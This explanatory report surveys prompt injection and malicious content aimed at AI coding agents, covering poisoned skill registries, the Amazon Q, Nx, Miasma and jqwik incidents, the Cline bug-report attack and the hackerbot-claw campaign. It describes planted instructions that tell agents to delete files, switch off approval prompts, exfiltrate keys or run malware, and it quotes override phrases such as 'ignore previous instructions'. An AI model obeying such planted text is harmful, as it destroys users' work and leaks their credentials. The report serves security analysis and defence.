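Unlike web pages, skills can include scripts that run with the user's privileges. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. (They are not the same team as Liu, Zhao and colleagues, who cited Snyk's scan.) The registries mostly index skills from public GitHub repositories, and neither vets them centrally.

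The researchers first searched the skills' scripts and instructions for suspicious patterns, using a language model to help judge the instructions, and flagged 4,287 skills. They then ran each one for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the fake keys to an outside server. Finally, two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security testing programs, which have good reasons to handle sensitive data.

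Most of the 157 skills relied on familiar criminal methods. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that 110 downloaded and ran outside code, often to steal passwords, without trying to override the agent's instructions. Another 16 tried to override the agent's instructions without downloading code, and eight did both. One email skill contained instructions to copy messages to the attacker without asking or telling the user. Another skill copied a legitimate presentation tool and added three lines that made the agent run a script that uploaded the user's files.

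Later collections of malicious skills look similar. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports that password theft and malicious installers were the main aims of 82 hidden malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which analysed 703 malicious skills from the ClawHub registry, describes most of them as supply-chain abuse moved into a new setting.

Many of these attacks still involve the model. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' sample, 84% of the malicious features were in the skill's written instructions and under 9% were in its scripts. An instruction to download and run a program has no effect until an agent or a person follows it. Malicious skills therefore combine the kinds of attack that the first section separated. The payload is often ordinary malware, but the attacker may still need to mislead a model into running it.

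The 0.16% figure is a minimum. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked a sample of 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills they had not confirmed as malicious, and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, the full 4,130 would include about 78 malicious skills, raising the share to 0.24%. Another 93% of the sample contained code or instructions that the test had not triggered. If all of those were malicious, the share would be about 4%. That seems unlikely, since untriggered code can be harmless, but the true figure could be several times the published one.

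The registries removed all 157 skills after Liu, Chen and colleagues reported them. The researchers treat the removals as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the registries might not have checked the skills very carefully. A registry loses almost nothing by deleting an obscure skill that a university team has called malware.

### Why 13.4% and 0.16% are compatible

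Snyk, a company that sells security scanning tools, reported in February 2026 that 13.4% of 3,984 skills it scanned contained critical issues. That is more than 80 times the share that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious.

Most of the gap probably comes from what the two teams counted. A critical issue is a feature that could be dangerous, whether or not anyone meant harm. For example, many honest developers, as well as attackers, write skills that download and run an installation script from the internet. Liu, Chen and colleagues counted a skill only if it misbehaved when they ran it and two people agreed that the behaviour was deliberate.

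Other automated scans have flagged many skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite a Cisco scan that rated 10.7% of skills as critical and an earlier academic study that classed 26.1% as potentially risky. In their own comparison, at most 1.1% of the skills flagged by the best scanner that read files without running them were confirmed as malicious.

The samples differed too. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which seems to describe the same project as Snyk's figures, covered every skill on ClawHub and the 100 most used on another registry, skills.sh. The researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. If these came from the same 3,984 skills, the confirmed share was 1.9%, about 12 times the share in the larger study. Counting copies of the same skill separately raised this figure, but it would probably have been higher if the researchers had had time to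 review everything their scanner flagged. So ClawHub probably did contain a higher share of malicious skills than the registries that Liu, Chen and colleagues searched.

*MalSkills* (2026) describes a later search of about 150,000 skills from seven registries. An automated detector flagged 620, and two of the researchers confirmed 400 of these as malicious.

| Study | Skills examined | Flagged automatically | Confirmed malicious |
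|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 3,984 | 13.4% | 76, if *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* describes the same scan |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 4.4% | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 0.4% | 400 (0.27%) |

Snyk has a commercial reason to publicise a high figure, and academic researchers who build a detector benefit from showing that it finds something, but neither interest makes the numbers wrong. The last column is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know the chance that a random skill is malware. The 13.4% is more useful to somebody running a registry, who needs to know how many skills will require a closer look.

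A registry's own checks reduce the risk but don't remove it. *MalSkills* reports malicious skills on all seven registries. These include ClawHub, which uses its own moderation system and the malware scanner VirusTotal, and skills.sh, which uses checks from Snyk and two other companies.

### A few prolific attackers

One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. These skills used the same template to impersonate 85 brands. Each included an assurance that users' credentials would stay private, but its installation instructions downloaded and ran code from the attacker's server.

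ClawHub shows the same concentration. *MalSkillBench* attributes the narrow range of attacks in its 703 skills to a few large campaigns. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* describes attackers uploading many skills at once and republishing the same skill under new names. *SKILLLITE* (2026), citing a March 2026 account by Cisco, lists the ClawHub campaign known as ClawHavoc among incidents showing that malicious skills can steal sensitive data, install malware and give attackers remote access to a machine.

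The size of such a campaign is a poor guide to the number of victims. Once an attacker has a template, the 85th skill takes almost no effort to make, and it may never have a single user. Attackers may even upload many skills because each one attracts few people. Registry operators' download logs could help settle this, but Liu, Chen and colleagues report no installation figures.

### Web pages compared with skills

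Malicious skills are about 200 times as common in registries as injected pages are on the web, with confirmed shares of about 1,600 per million skills and 8 per million pages. The skills are also far more likely to be intended to cause harm.

An agent that read 100 pages a day, chosen at random from the ones that Khodayari and colleagues searched, would encounter a page with an injection about once every three and a half years. Only around one injection in a hundred contains a command or is meant to obtain a secret. A developer who installs 20 skills at random from the two registries has about a 3% chance of getting at least one of the confirmed malicious ones.

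People and agents don't pick pages or skills at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones, so an agent that follows search results would normally encounter fewer injections than estimated. An attacker can offset this by manipulating search results, as in the Zscaler cases. Impersonating a well-known brand probably gives a malicious skill a similar advantage, because people search for tools they already know.

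Web pages and skills also differ in who delivers the payload. An agent can find a web page while working on an ordinary question, without the user seeing the address, but a user normally has to find and install a skill. Once the skill is installed, the attacker has fewer obstacles left, because its scripts can run with the user's privileges and the agent has reason to treat its instructions as legitimate, much as it does with a rules file. Scans can't show how often agents then follow the instructions; measuring that requires controlled tests.

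The scans found mostly pranks on web pages and password theft in the skill registries. If the need for a user's help were a serious deterrent, we might expect nearly the opposite, because attacks on web pages can often do without that help. Criminals may prefer the more reliable method. A malicious skill that gets installed can run ordinary malware, whereas an injection on a web page has to get a model to follow it while the model is doing something else. Criminals have also long spread malware through software that people choose to install, and they already have the tools for it. This suggests that many attackers are willing to involve a user, though we can't tell from this how many users they reach.

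### What the scans could have missed

The web studies concentrated on pages that anyone can visit. An attacker targeting coding agents would have good reason to plant instructions elsewhere, such as in a README, a code comment, a bug report or a software package, because coding agents read those most. The skill studies examined material from GitHub, but only skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that their work also missed private repositories and skills that people share directly or within a company. Emails and internal chat messages are just as hard for outsiders to scan.

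Searching for known phrases also favours crude attacks. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tried to replace the model's task outright, but that is partly because they searched for phrases like "ignore previous instructions". They acknowledge that their method misses disguised injections, new wordings, most languages other than English and text inside images, and they call their count a lower bound. A search for such phrases could easily have missed the disguised AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found. Google's finding that attacks on the web are unsophisticated has the same weakness, because its researchers also began with popular phrases and acknowledge that they might have missed uncommon ones.

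Some attackers can hide from a scan completely. A website can show an injection only to visitors that appear to be AI agents and show everyone else an ordinary page. A skill can wait more than 60 seconds, or until it receives a particular codeword, before doing anything. A poisoned asset can also fetch its payload only at runtime, as 0DIN's repository did.

The counts also go out of date quickly. By January 2026, about a third of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues had found in the visible or hidden text of web pages were gone. The skill registries have changed even more. When Liu, Chen and colleagues repeated their collection later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in January. If 0.16% of them were still malicious, there would have been nearly 2,000 malicious skills, but that share may have changed.

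None of these scans recorded what agents did outside the laboratory, but some website owners may have that information. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections, on 18 hosts, that were traps for AI agents. Many tell an agent to contact a particular address or otherwise reveal itself, so the owner can tell when one has obeyed. Researchers who collected the owners' logs could count real cases of obedience. However, most of the visitors were probably web crawlers, and contacting an address is much less harmful than handing over a password.

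## Incidents in which a developer brought the attack in

Scans can't follow a payload after it leaves a web page or registry, but investigators of a real incident sometimes can. Four incidents between July 2025 and June 2026 involved software that developers already used: Amazon's coding extension, the build tool Nx, hundreds of package releases infected by the Miasma worm, and the Java testing library jqwik. All four included text written for an AI model, but only the jqwik text relied entirely on an agent obeying something it read during its normal work.

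### Amazon's tampered extension

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), available as an extension for Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system held a GitHub access token with inappropriate permissions. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the automated release process shipped that code to users in version 1.84.0.

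The code was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line agent on the user's computer and give it a prompt. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) describes instructions to delete local files and cloud resources, including stored data, virtual servers and user accounts, under the pretext of "cleaning". The attack combined a tampered release with malware that uses an installed agent.

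The attack on the Amazon Q Developer extension for Visual Studio Code failed because the injected code contained a syntax error. According to Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, the code started when a user launched the extension, but the error stopped it from taking effect. The tampered extension had reached users' computers, but the prompt apparently never reached an agent, so it got no further than the planted level.

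An Amazon spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that "no customer resources were impacted". Amazon has an interest in saying so, but outsiders could check its main reason, which makes it better evidence than an assurance that no customer had complained. AWS published a digital fingerprint of the faulty release, so anyone who still had a copy could confirm it was the right one and look for the error.

The attacker claimed to be exposing "AI security theater", according to CyberInsider (2025). If that was the real aim, the error may have been deliberate, although an accidental one would look the same. CyberInsider also reports that the researcher Michael Bargury used public GitHub logs to trace the attack to July 13, ten days before AWS published its account.

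Users only had to install an official extension or receive an update, which Visual Studio Code normally installs automatically. Few would have had reason to object. The error in the attacker's code saved them, but a more careful attacker might not have made it. The tampered Claude Code extension of October 2026 also had a fault, according to Cursor, but it still planted a login key.

### Malware that asked the agent for help

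A month after the Amazon incident, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building and testing JavaScript projects. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) puts Nx's downloads at 4.6 million a week. The malicious versions appeared on August 26 and stayed online for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025), who analysed the attack for the security company StepSecurity. The attackers had stolen the tokens needed to publish packages by exploiting a vulnerable automated job on GitHub, according to Hive Pro, another security company.

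The malicious code ran as soon as someone installed the package. It looked for passwords and keys, and checked whether the machine had Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with instructions to search the computer for sensitive files. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reproduces the code, which ran each agent with options that switched off its approval prompts.

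The malware gave its prompt to the agent in the way a user would, so this wasn't indirect prompt injection. Even an agent that could perfectly distinguish its user's words from a stranger's would have attributed the prompt to the user. It could have refused only if it recognised that the task itself was suspicious.

As in NVIDIA's proof of concept, hostile code was already running on the machine, so the attackers didn't need an agent to steal files. According to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, the technique builds on an older one, "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted tools already installed. An agent can look for interesting files without a programmer listing every possible location. Using an agent may also help malware avoid detection, since a scanner that looks for suspicious code could miss a search described in English.

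Wiz found that the attackers changed the prompt during the attack. They may have been trying to get better results or fewer refusals, but the changes alone don't show how the agents responded.

The Nx attack as a whole clearly caused harm. Okta reports the theft of thousands of developer credentials, and Hive Pro reports more than 1,700 affected users and 20,000 stolen files. The attackers also used stolen GitHub accounts to make private repositories public. They put leaked data in repositories with "s1ngularity-repository" in their names, which made victims unusually easy to find. Investigators would have had much less to count if the attackers had sent everything to a private server.

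The agents' contribution is harder to establish because the totals don't separate files that an agent found from those the malware collected by itself. With so many machines affected and the approval prompts switched off, some agents probably followed the malware's instructions. But the malware could also have stolen keys from developers who had no AI tool installed.

Kurmi calls Nx the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools in this way. Gooding and colleagues call it one of the first, which seems safer because the Amazon attacker had tried something similar in July.

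Nx also helps show how far download figures can overstate the number of victims. At its average rate, Nx would have had about 137,000 downloads in five hours. The 1,700 known victims are about 1.2% of that. Many projects stay on a fixed version, and some downloads are automated or repeated, so although the true number of victims may be higher than 1,700, it is very unlikely to be near 137,000.

### How Miasma spread

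Miasma descends from Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads itself) that appeared on npm in September 2025. According to Xakep's *Исходный код червя Miasma опубликован на GitHub* (2026), Miasma infects a developer's machine, steals credentials, and uses them to alter repositories and publish infected versions of legitimate packages. Developers who install those packages can then be infected too.

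The Miasma worm infected 32 of the software company Red Hat's npm packages in 72 seconds on June 1, 2026, according to iThome's *Miasma蠕蟲原始碼外洩，供應鏈攻擊工具包現身GitHub*. A second wave two days later infected another 57 packages and spread more than 286 malicious versions. By June 11, the security company Socket had counted 474 compromised package releases, Xakep reports.

Together, the Red Hat packages had nearly 117,000 downloads a week, according to Clubic's *Le code source d'une des pires cyberattaques de 2026* (2026). The attackers had taken over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and used it to run a genuine build process. ITPro's *Developers urged to remain vigilant amid continued Miasma malware risks*, citing the security company Cloudsmith, explains that the malicious releases therefore carried valid provenance records, which are signed statements of how and where a package was built. A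 developer who checked these records would have found nothing wrong.

Miasma's spread is itself evidence of harm, because the worm can publish an infected package only by using an account or token that belongs to someone else. One maintainer can control many packages, and one package can have several infected versions, so the 474 releases don't represent 474 victims.

Xakep reports that when Miasma uses a stolen GitHub token to send data out, it checks every 60 seconds whether the token still works. If the owner has revoked it, the malware starts deleting files from the owner's home folder. A victim therefore needs to remove the malware before revoking the token, although revoking stolen tokens is normally the right response.

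### The 73 Microsoft repositories

On June 5, the worm reached Microsoft, which owns GitHub. According to StepSecurity's *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (2026), someone used a contributor's compromised account to add one malicious commit (a recorded change) to a project called Azure/durabletask. GitHub then disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations. Several reports say instead that the worm infected 73 Microsoft repositories, and Clubic adds that this took less than two minutes, but StepSecurity's account is better supported.

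*GitHub nukes 70+ Microsoft repos, breaks CI/CD pipelines, following suspected worm infections* (Jones, 2026) reports that GitHub took the repositories down within 105 seconds, so the two-minute figure also describes GitHub's response. Some of the others may also have been infected, but 73 is the number that GitHub switched off, and Microsoft restored them all after a review. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* was right to call the exact extent of the breach unclear.

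*Miasma-Wurm* describes five files that the malicious commit added. They included configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Visual Studio Code that could run the malware when a developer opened the folder, without the model having to follow any instruction. For Cursor, the attackers instead used a prompt injection that presented running the malware as a necessary part of setting up the project.

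SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) counts seven files across the wider campaign, including three for package managers. All seven led to the same malware, so a developer could avoid one trigger and still set off another. The attackers seem to have used prompt injection as one of several methods, and relied mostly on those that didn't require a model to follow their instructions.

According to *Miasma-Wurm*, copying the repository was harmless because the malware ran only after a developer opened the copy. SafeDep's conclusion that opening a cloned repository "is no longer safe" is a little too strong for someone opening it for the first time, because Claude Code and Visual Studio Code normally ask whether the user trusts a new folder. But a regular contributor to durabletask would probably have accepted that prompt long before the attack.

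StepSecurity's researchers recommend checking a cloned project's hidden configuration folders before opening it. This is sensible for someone trying an unfamiliar project, but much less practical for developers who fetch their colleagues' changes several times a day. Those developers are the most exposed to a hijacked account.

Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* quotes Microsoft as saying it had notified "a small number of customers who may have pulled down content" from the repositories. This doesn't establish that any of them opened the project in a coding tool. Ordinary package installations could also account for Miasma's spread elsewhere. The worm caused real harm, but the evidence shows only that its Cursor instructions were planted, and there are no confirmed victims of the tools' configuration files either.

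### Arguments over the published worm

Miasma's source code appeared on GitHub in early June, through compromised developer accounts. SafeDep warned that this could lead to new versions and more attacks, according to Xakep. Rami McCarthy of Wiz was less worried, noting that researchers already understood how Miasma worked and that the earlier publication of Shai-Hulud's code had not led to a surge in attacks.

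Clubic draws nearly the opposite conclusion from that earlier publication. A criminal group called TeamPCP released the code on May 12 and invited others to use it. A wave of infections affected more than 320 npm packages on May 19, and the Red Hat and Microsoft attacks followed in June.

The timing fits Clubic's explanation, but ITPro attributes Miasma to TeamPCP itself. If that is correct, the June attackers already had the code and did not need it to be public, so evidence of copycats would have to come from attacks by other groups. The published kit can add malicious settings to six AI coding tools, so less skilled attackers would no longer have to work out how to do this themselves.

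### A protest message for agents

On May 25, 2026, Johannes Link, the maintainer of the jqwik library, released version 1.10.0 with a new message that appears whenever someone runs tests. The message contains an instruction to disregard previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. *protestware for coding agents* (2026) explains that the library then erases the line from an ordinary terminal, so a person watching the tests wouldn't see it, but a coding agent that captures the output receives the whole message. The incident involved no stolen accounts or ordinary malware.

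An agent asked to "fix the failing tests" would read this kind of output without visiting a suspicious web page or opening a stranger's project.

Link considers generative AI unethical and called the message "openly communicated resistance". The release notes strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents. Software with a built-in protest is called protestware, and *protestware for coding agents* compares jqwik with several earlier cases. In 2022, the package node-ipc overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus, while other packages only printed anti-war messages. jqwik also only prints text, but that text can cause damage if a coding agent follows it.

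This makes the change difficult for security tools to catch. Scanners look for signs such as unexpected network connections or file changes, and the new version of jqwik made neither. Its provenance record was also valid, because the real maintainer had released it through the usual process. As the Red Hat and jqwik releases show, a valid provenance record can confirm who made a package but not that it is safe.

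A maintainer who wanted to destroy files could have put a deletion command directly in the library, as the node-ipc case shows. Using a prompt instead makes the attack less reliable but makes the package look far less dangerous. The maintainer can also blame the result on a mistake by the agent or on whoever allowed it to run commands.

A user noticed the message two days after the release, after an update proposed by Dependabot, which automatically suggests newer versions of a project's dependencies. *protestware for coding agents* notes that few projects spend much time reviewing a minor update to something they use only for testing.

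According to TechSpot, the developer Ramon Batllet raised the problem on GitHub and reported that Claude had identified the instruction and hadn't deleted his code. His account is good evidence that the text reached an agent during real work, which puts jqwik at the second level. It also shows that an agent doesn't always follow the commands it reads.

One refusal isn't enough to estimate how often Claude Code would refuse, and Link's wording made the attack fairly easy to spot. "Disregard previous instructions" is among the most familiar phrases in prompt injection, and deleting tests is an unusual way to fix them. An instruction that looked like a plausible build error might have been more likely to work, as with the setup command in 0DIN's demonstration.

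It is less clear whether any other agent obeyed. Playtech's *Experimentul care a păcălit AI-ul*, citing The Register, reports that several agents followed the instruction and removed important files, but it doesn't identify the agents or the affected projects. Playtech also describes many complaints on the library's GitHub page, though people had good reason to complain about the message even if their agents ignored it.

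Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) describes only what could have happened in a project that passed test output to an agent. Batllet likewise warned that a less robust agent could cause problems ranging "from inconvenient to severe". The report that an agent obeyed the message remains unconfirmed without a session record showing the message followed by a deletion.

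The damage would also depend on whether the developer had saved the tests in version control. Saved tests could be restored easily, but weeks of unsaved changes might be lost. Link initially kept the message after users objected. According to Playtech, a later version no longer includes an instruction to delete anything, only one for agents not to use the library.

### Software that already has users

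The four incidents reached different levels of evidence, and the attack as a whole often got further than the text written for a model:

| Incident | What users did | Attack as a whole | Text written for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Installed or updated an extension | Code started but failed | Planted |
| Nx | Installed or updated a package | Harmful | Probably obeyed on some machines |
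| Miasma | Installed a package or opened a project | Harmful | Planted |
| jqwik | Updated a library and ran tests | Delivered | Delivered |

None of these cases confirms that an agent harmed its user because it mistook a stranger's text for the user's instructions. The Nx case comes closest, but its prompt reached the agent as though the user had typed it.

These cases do more to weaken the argument that attacks stay small because they need a user's help. Every attack needed somebody to install, update, open or run something, but Amazon Q, Nx and jqwik already had users who trusted them. The attackers didn't have to persuade people to try an unknown project, whereas the people behind ClawHavoc had to attract users to new skills.

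In the chat-group example, most of the protection came from the 70% of people who never opened the poisoned repository. With trusted software, the share of people who avoid the attack depends mainly on how many update before someone removes the bad version. Suppose that 100,000 developers use a package and each updates it once every 30 days, at a random time. A malicious version would reach about 700 of them if it stayed online for five hours, and nearly 6,700 if it stayed online for two days. This hypothetical example shows why quick detection can matter more than whether an attack needs a user's help.

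Waiting before installing new releases would help. A developer who waited one day would have avoided the malicious versions of Nx, and one who waited three days would have had time to hear about jqwik. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and it works only if somebody examines the new version in the meantime, as Socket's automated scanner did for Nx. Delaying package updates would not have protected a durabletask contributor who fetched the latest changes directly from the repository.

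Breaking into trusted software is the hard part of such an attack, and that difficulty can still limit the number of victims. The attacker in the Amazon case needed an access token, and the Nx attackers had to find a flaw in an automated job. Miasma makes breaking in easier because each victim may provide the access needed for the next attack.

If each infected maintainer's packages reach 500 other maintainers before anyone removes them, and 0.4% of those become infected, each victim produces two more on average. At that rate, the tenth round alone produces about 1,000 new victims. If faster removal cuts the share to 0.1%, each victim produces only half a new victim on average, and an outbreak that starts with one person reaches about two victims in total. The user's part is the same in both cases, so whether the worm spreads or dies out depends on how many people install the package before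 someone removes it.

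## Incidents in which outsiders reached the agent directly

Those four incidents all required someone to install or open something, but anyone with a free GitHub account can write to an unattended agent that reads public bug reports. Cline's developers, who make an open-source coding agent, ran such an agent for seven weeks. Their case is the clearest test so far of the claim that a user has to deliver the attack.

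### From a bug report to a software release

On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers set up an automated GitHub job that started Claude whenever somebody filed a bug report. The agent was meant to investigate the report and reply. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, explains that any GitHub user could trigger the agent and that it could run commands. The title of each report went directly into the agent's prompt.

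Claude Code's GitHub tool normally checks whether the person triggering it has permission to change the project, but Cline's developers had turned off this check so that the agent could answer everyone.

The agent could read the project's code and edit bug reports, but it couldn't change the code. However, GitHub shares a store of temporary files among a project's automated jobs, and an attacker who got the agent to run a command could leave altered files there. Another job, which published a test version of Cline every night, would then load those files and run the attacker's code. That job had access to the tokens for publishing Cline's software.

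The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December. Khan (2026) points out in *Clinejection* that the nightly tokens could also publish Cline's regular releases, because the registries tie a token to a publisher or a package and not to one kind of release. A single bug report could therefore have led to a tampered update for Cline's editor extension, and the company had recently celebrated five million installs.

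Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, followed up three times over the next five weeks and got no substantive reply. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes. Its developers then replaced their publishing tokens, but they deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The page they used to check their work listed no active tokens.

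On February 17, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The release was available for about eight hours.

### How the token was probably stolen

Rizwan confirms that the flaw existed and that somebody used a compromised token, but says only that an attacker could obtain the token through a bug report. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor exploited the flaw. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* qualifies its account with "reportedly". Khan called the bug-report agent "the most obvious path" but said it was unclear whether the attacker had used it.

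However, Khan had found traces of an attack. Several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way between January 31 and February 3. The failures matched a sign left by a tool Khan had written and published for this type of attack, so somebody had probably planted files in the shared store.

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) describes a deleted bug report that may have been the start of this attack. Michael Bargury, who also traced the Amazon Q attack, later recovered the report from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account with a name resembling one of GitHub's own had filed it on January 28. Its title contained an instruction for Claude to install a package that led to code under the attacker's control. Five minutes later, the account closed the report and changed its title to "user error".

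The attacker's wording closely followed Khan's own tests. Khan had run these on a public copy of Cline's project, so the attacker could read them 12 days before Khan published his findings. Khan had privately warned Cline almost four weeks before the attack, but his public tests had revealed the method.

This prompt injection is unusually well documented. The report Bargury recovered shows that somebody planted the text in the real project. The text almost certainly reached the agent, because each new report started the agent and the report's title was part of the prompt. Claude probably obeyed, since it ran the attacker's command in all of Khan's tests. But nobody has published a session record of Claude handling the real report, and the attacker deleted the scripts that the report pointed to. (Bargury writes in one place that he couldn't recover them, but elsewhere lists one as recovered.)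 The first suspicious failure came three days after the report, and the same account filed several more reports in between, so one of those may have been the one that worked.

The evidence about who published the February release is weaker. On February 10, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working credentials for Cline's npm package and for OpenVSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked every earlier token. The claim about npm turned out to be true, so the sender had probably stolen the token or knew who had. But the email doesn't identify the sender as the owner of the account that filed the January report. Bargury attributes the whole attack to that account with high confidence, which seems reasonable for the prompt injection but rather strong for the release.

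### Why the damage was small

*Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites StepSecurity's estimate that people downloaded the tampered version about 4,000 times. It also reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which is independent evidence that the tampered version installed OpenClaw on real machines.

The program normally had around 90,000 downloads a week, according to the security company Socket. That is about 4,300 in an average eight hours, so the tampered version was downloaded roughly as often as any Cline release would have been. As with Nx, some of these downloads will have been automated.

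Rizwan calls the impact on users low because the payload was benign, the package was available only briefly and the editor extension was unaffected. The benign payload matters most, and outsiders can check it by comparing the package with the previous version. Rizwan also writes that OpenClaw poses no security risk, which slightly understates the risk, since an attacker could misdirect an agent that users never asked for. Cline's developers compared every release since December with the project's source code and found no other unauthorised version.

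Bargury objects to the low severity rating and calls the breach "as high as it gets", but he is describing what the access would have allowed, while Rizwan is describing what happened. The damage was small mainly because the attacker chose a harmless payload. Whoever held the npm token could have published a password stealer instead. If the thief also had the extension's tokens from early February, as Khan feared, he could have reached far more people in the week or so before Cline replaced the tokens.

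Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter, partly because the same account had just probed a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters to attack. This would explain the harmless payload, although installing unrequested software on thousands of strangers' machines goes well beyond a normal bug hunt.

StepSecurity's automated monitoring flagged the attacker's release within 14 minutes, but Cline took almost eight hours to publish a clean version. The delay may have been partly because the attacker published the release at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time.

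The need for a user's help did not limit the first half of this attack. Once Cline's developers decided in December to let the agent answer everyone, any stranger could reach it. Rizwan now describes this as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands. In the second half, users only had to install or update a program they already trusted, as they normally would.

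### A bot that attacked automated jobs

Shortly after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking other projects. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, lists seven targets between February 21 and March 2, including projects belonging to Microsoft, Datadog and Aqua Security. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, though Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, more cautiously calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous". The account also asked for donations in cryptocurrency and, according to Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review*, kept a public scoreboard of its successes.

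Accounts also differ on how many projects the attacker ran code in. Sharma gives the number as four, five and six in different parts of the same article, while Cohen confirms three. Datadog's engineers have since confirmed that it happened in one of their projects, which wasn't among Cohen's three, so the attacker seems to have run code in at least four of the seven.

In those successes, the attacker mostly sent pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and exploited ordinary mistakes in the jobs that checked them. Some jobs ran code from the pull request itself, and others treated part of a filename or the name of a branch as a command. The attacks didn't depend on misleading a model at the target.

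The worst damage was to Trivy, Aqua Security's widely used vulnerability scanner. The attacker used a stolen token to make the project private and delete years of releases. A tampered version of Trivy's editor extension also appeared. Pillar Security reports that the extension started any coding agents on a developer's machine in their most permissive mode and prompted them to collect and send out keys, much as the Nx malware did.

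In attacks on two of the seven organisations, the attacker tried to mislead an unattended agent. These cases are valuable because the defenders had records of what the agent received and how it responded.

Datadog used Claude to assign incoming bug reports to teams. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Datadog engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes two reports filed about 15 minutes apart on February 27. Both included text telling Claude to ignore its instructions. The first then told it to label every open report, and the second told it to add the bot to a file listing the people responsible for the code. The job's output shows that Claude identified both as malicious and continued its normal task.

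The other target was ambient-code, a project that used Claude Code to review pull requests. The attacker sent a pull request that replaced the project's CLAUDE.md file with instructions to deface another file and post a fake approval. The review job loaded the new file as the project's own rules. Claude refused to follow them and posted a warning. The attacker tried again with instructions that looked more like genuine review guidelines. Claude refused those too and recommended that nobody merge the change.

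Agents normally treat a rules file as authoritative, but Claude was reviewing the change that added this one, so it could see that a stranger had just written the instructions. It would usually lack that advantage. An agent opening a cloned project for the first time, for example, would have nothing to compare the instructions with.

Claude's refusal of all four attempts is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. If each attempt had a 50% chance of succeeding, all four would still fail one time in sixteen. Most of the wording was also crude, like jqwik's, while the text Claude obeyed in Khan's tests looked like a tool error followed by a routine installation step. Khan's tests also used Opus 4.5, while ambient-code used Sonnet 4.6.

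Sharma's account of the campaign suggests that restricted permissions also limited the attack, although he writes that Claude's detection was the only defence that held. The ambient-code job let Claude run only a few commands for reading and commenting, so it could have posted the fake approval but couldn't have changed any files. At Datadog, Hamsen and colleagues found that a misled agent couldn't have reached any sensitive secrets. In the other Datadog project, where the attacker did run code, rules protecting the main branch limited the result to a harmless commit on a new branch.

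The attacker in this campaign also made repeated attempts, as the calculation about fifty messages assumed. On awesome-go, a popular list of software, the attacker tried six times in 18 hours, and only the last two attempts worked. At Datadog, the second pull request came 18 minutes after the first and built on it. Datadog's automated reviewer had already raised an alarm, but the attacker's command ran 15 seconds after the second pull request appeared, too soon for a person to intervene. Public projects also help attackers because the instructions given to an agent are often visible to everyone. The text aimed at Datadog's agent mentioned a specific warning from the agent's prompt.

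### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University showed that three widely used agents could leak credentials in a similar setting. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* names them as Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan called the method "Comment and Control", after the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct malware. The attacks use GitHub both to send instructions to the agent and to return the stolen data to the attacker.

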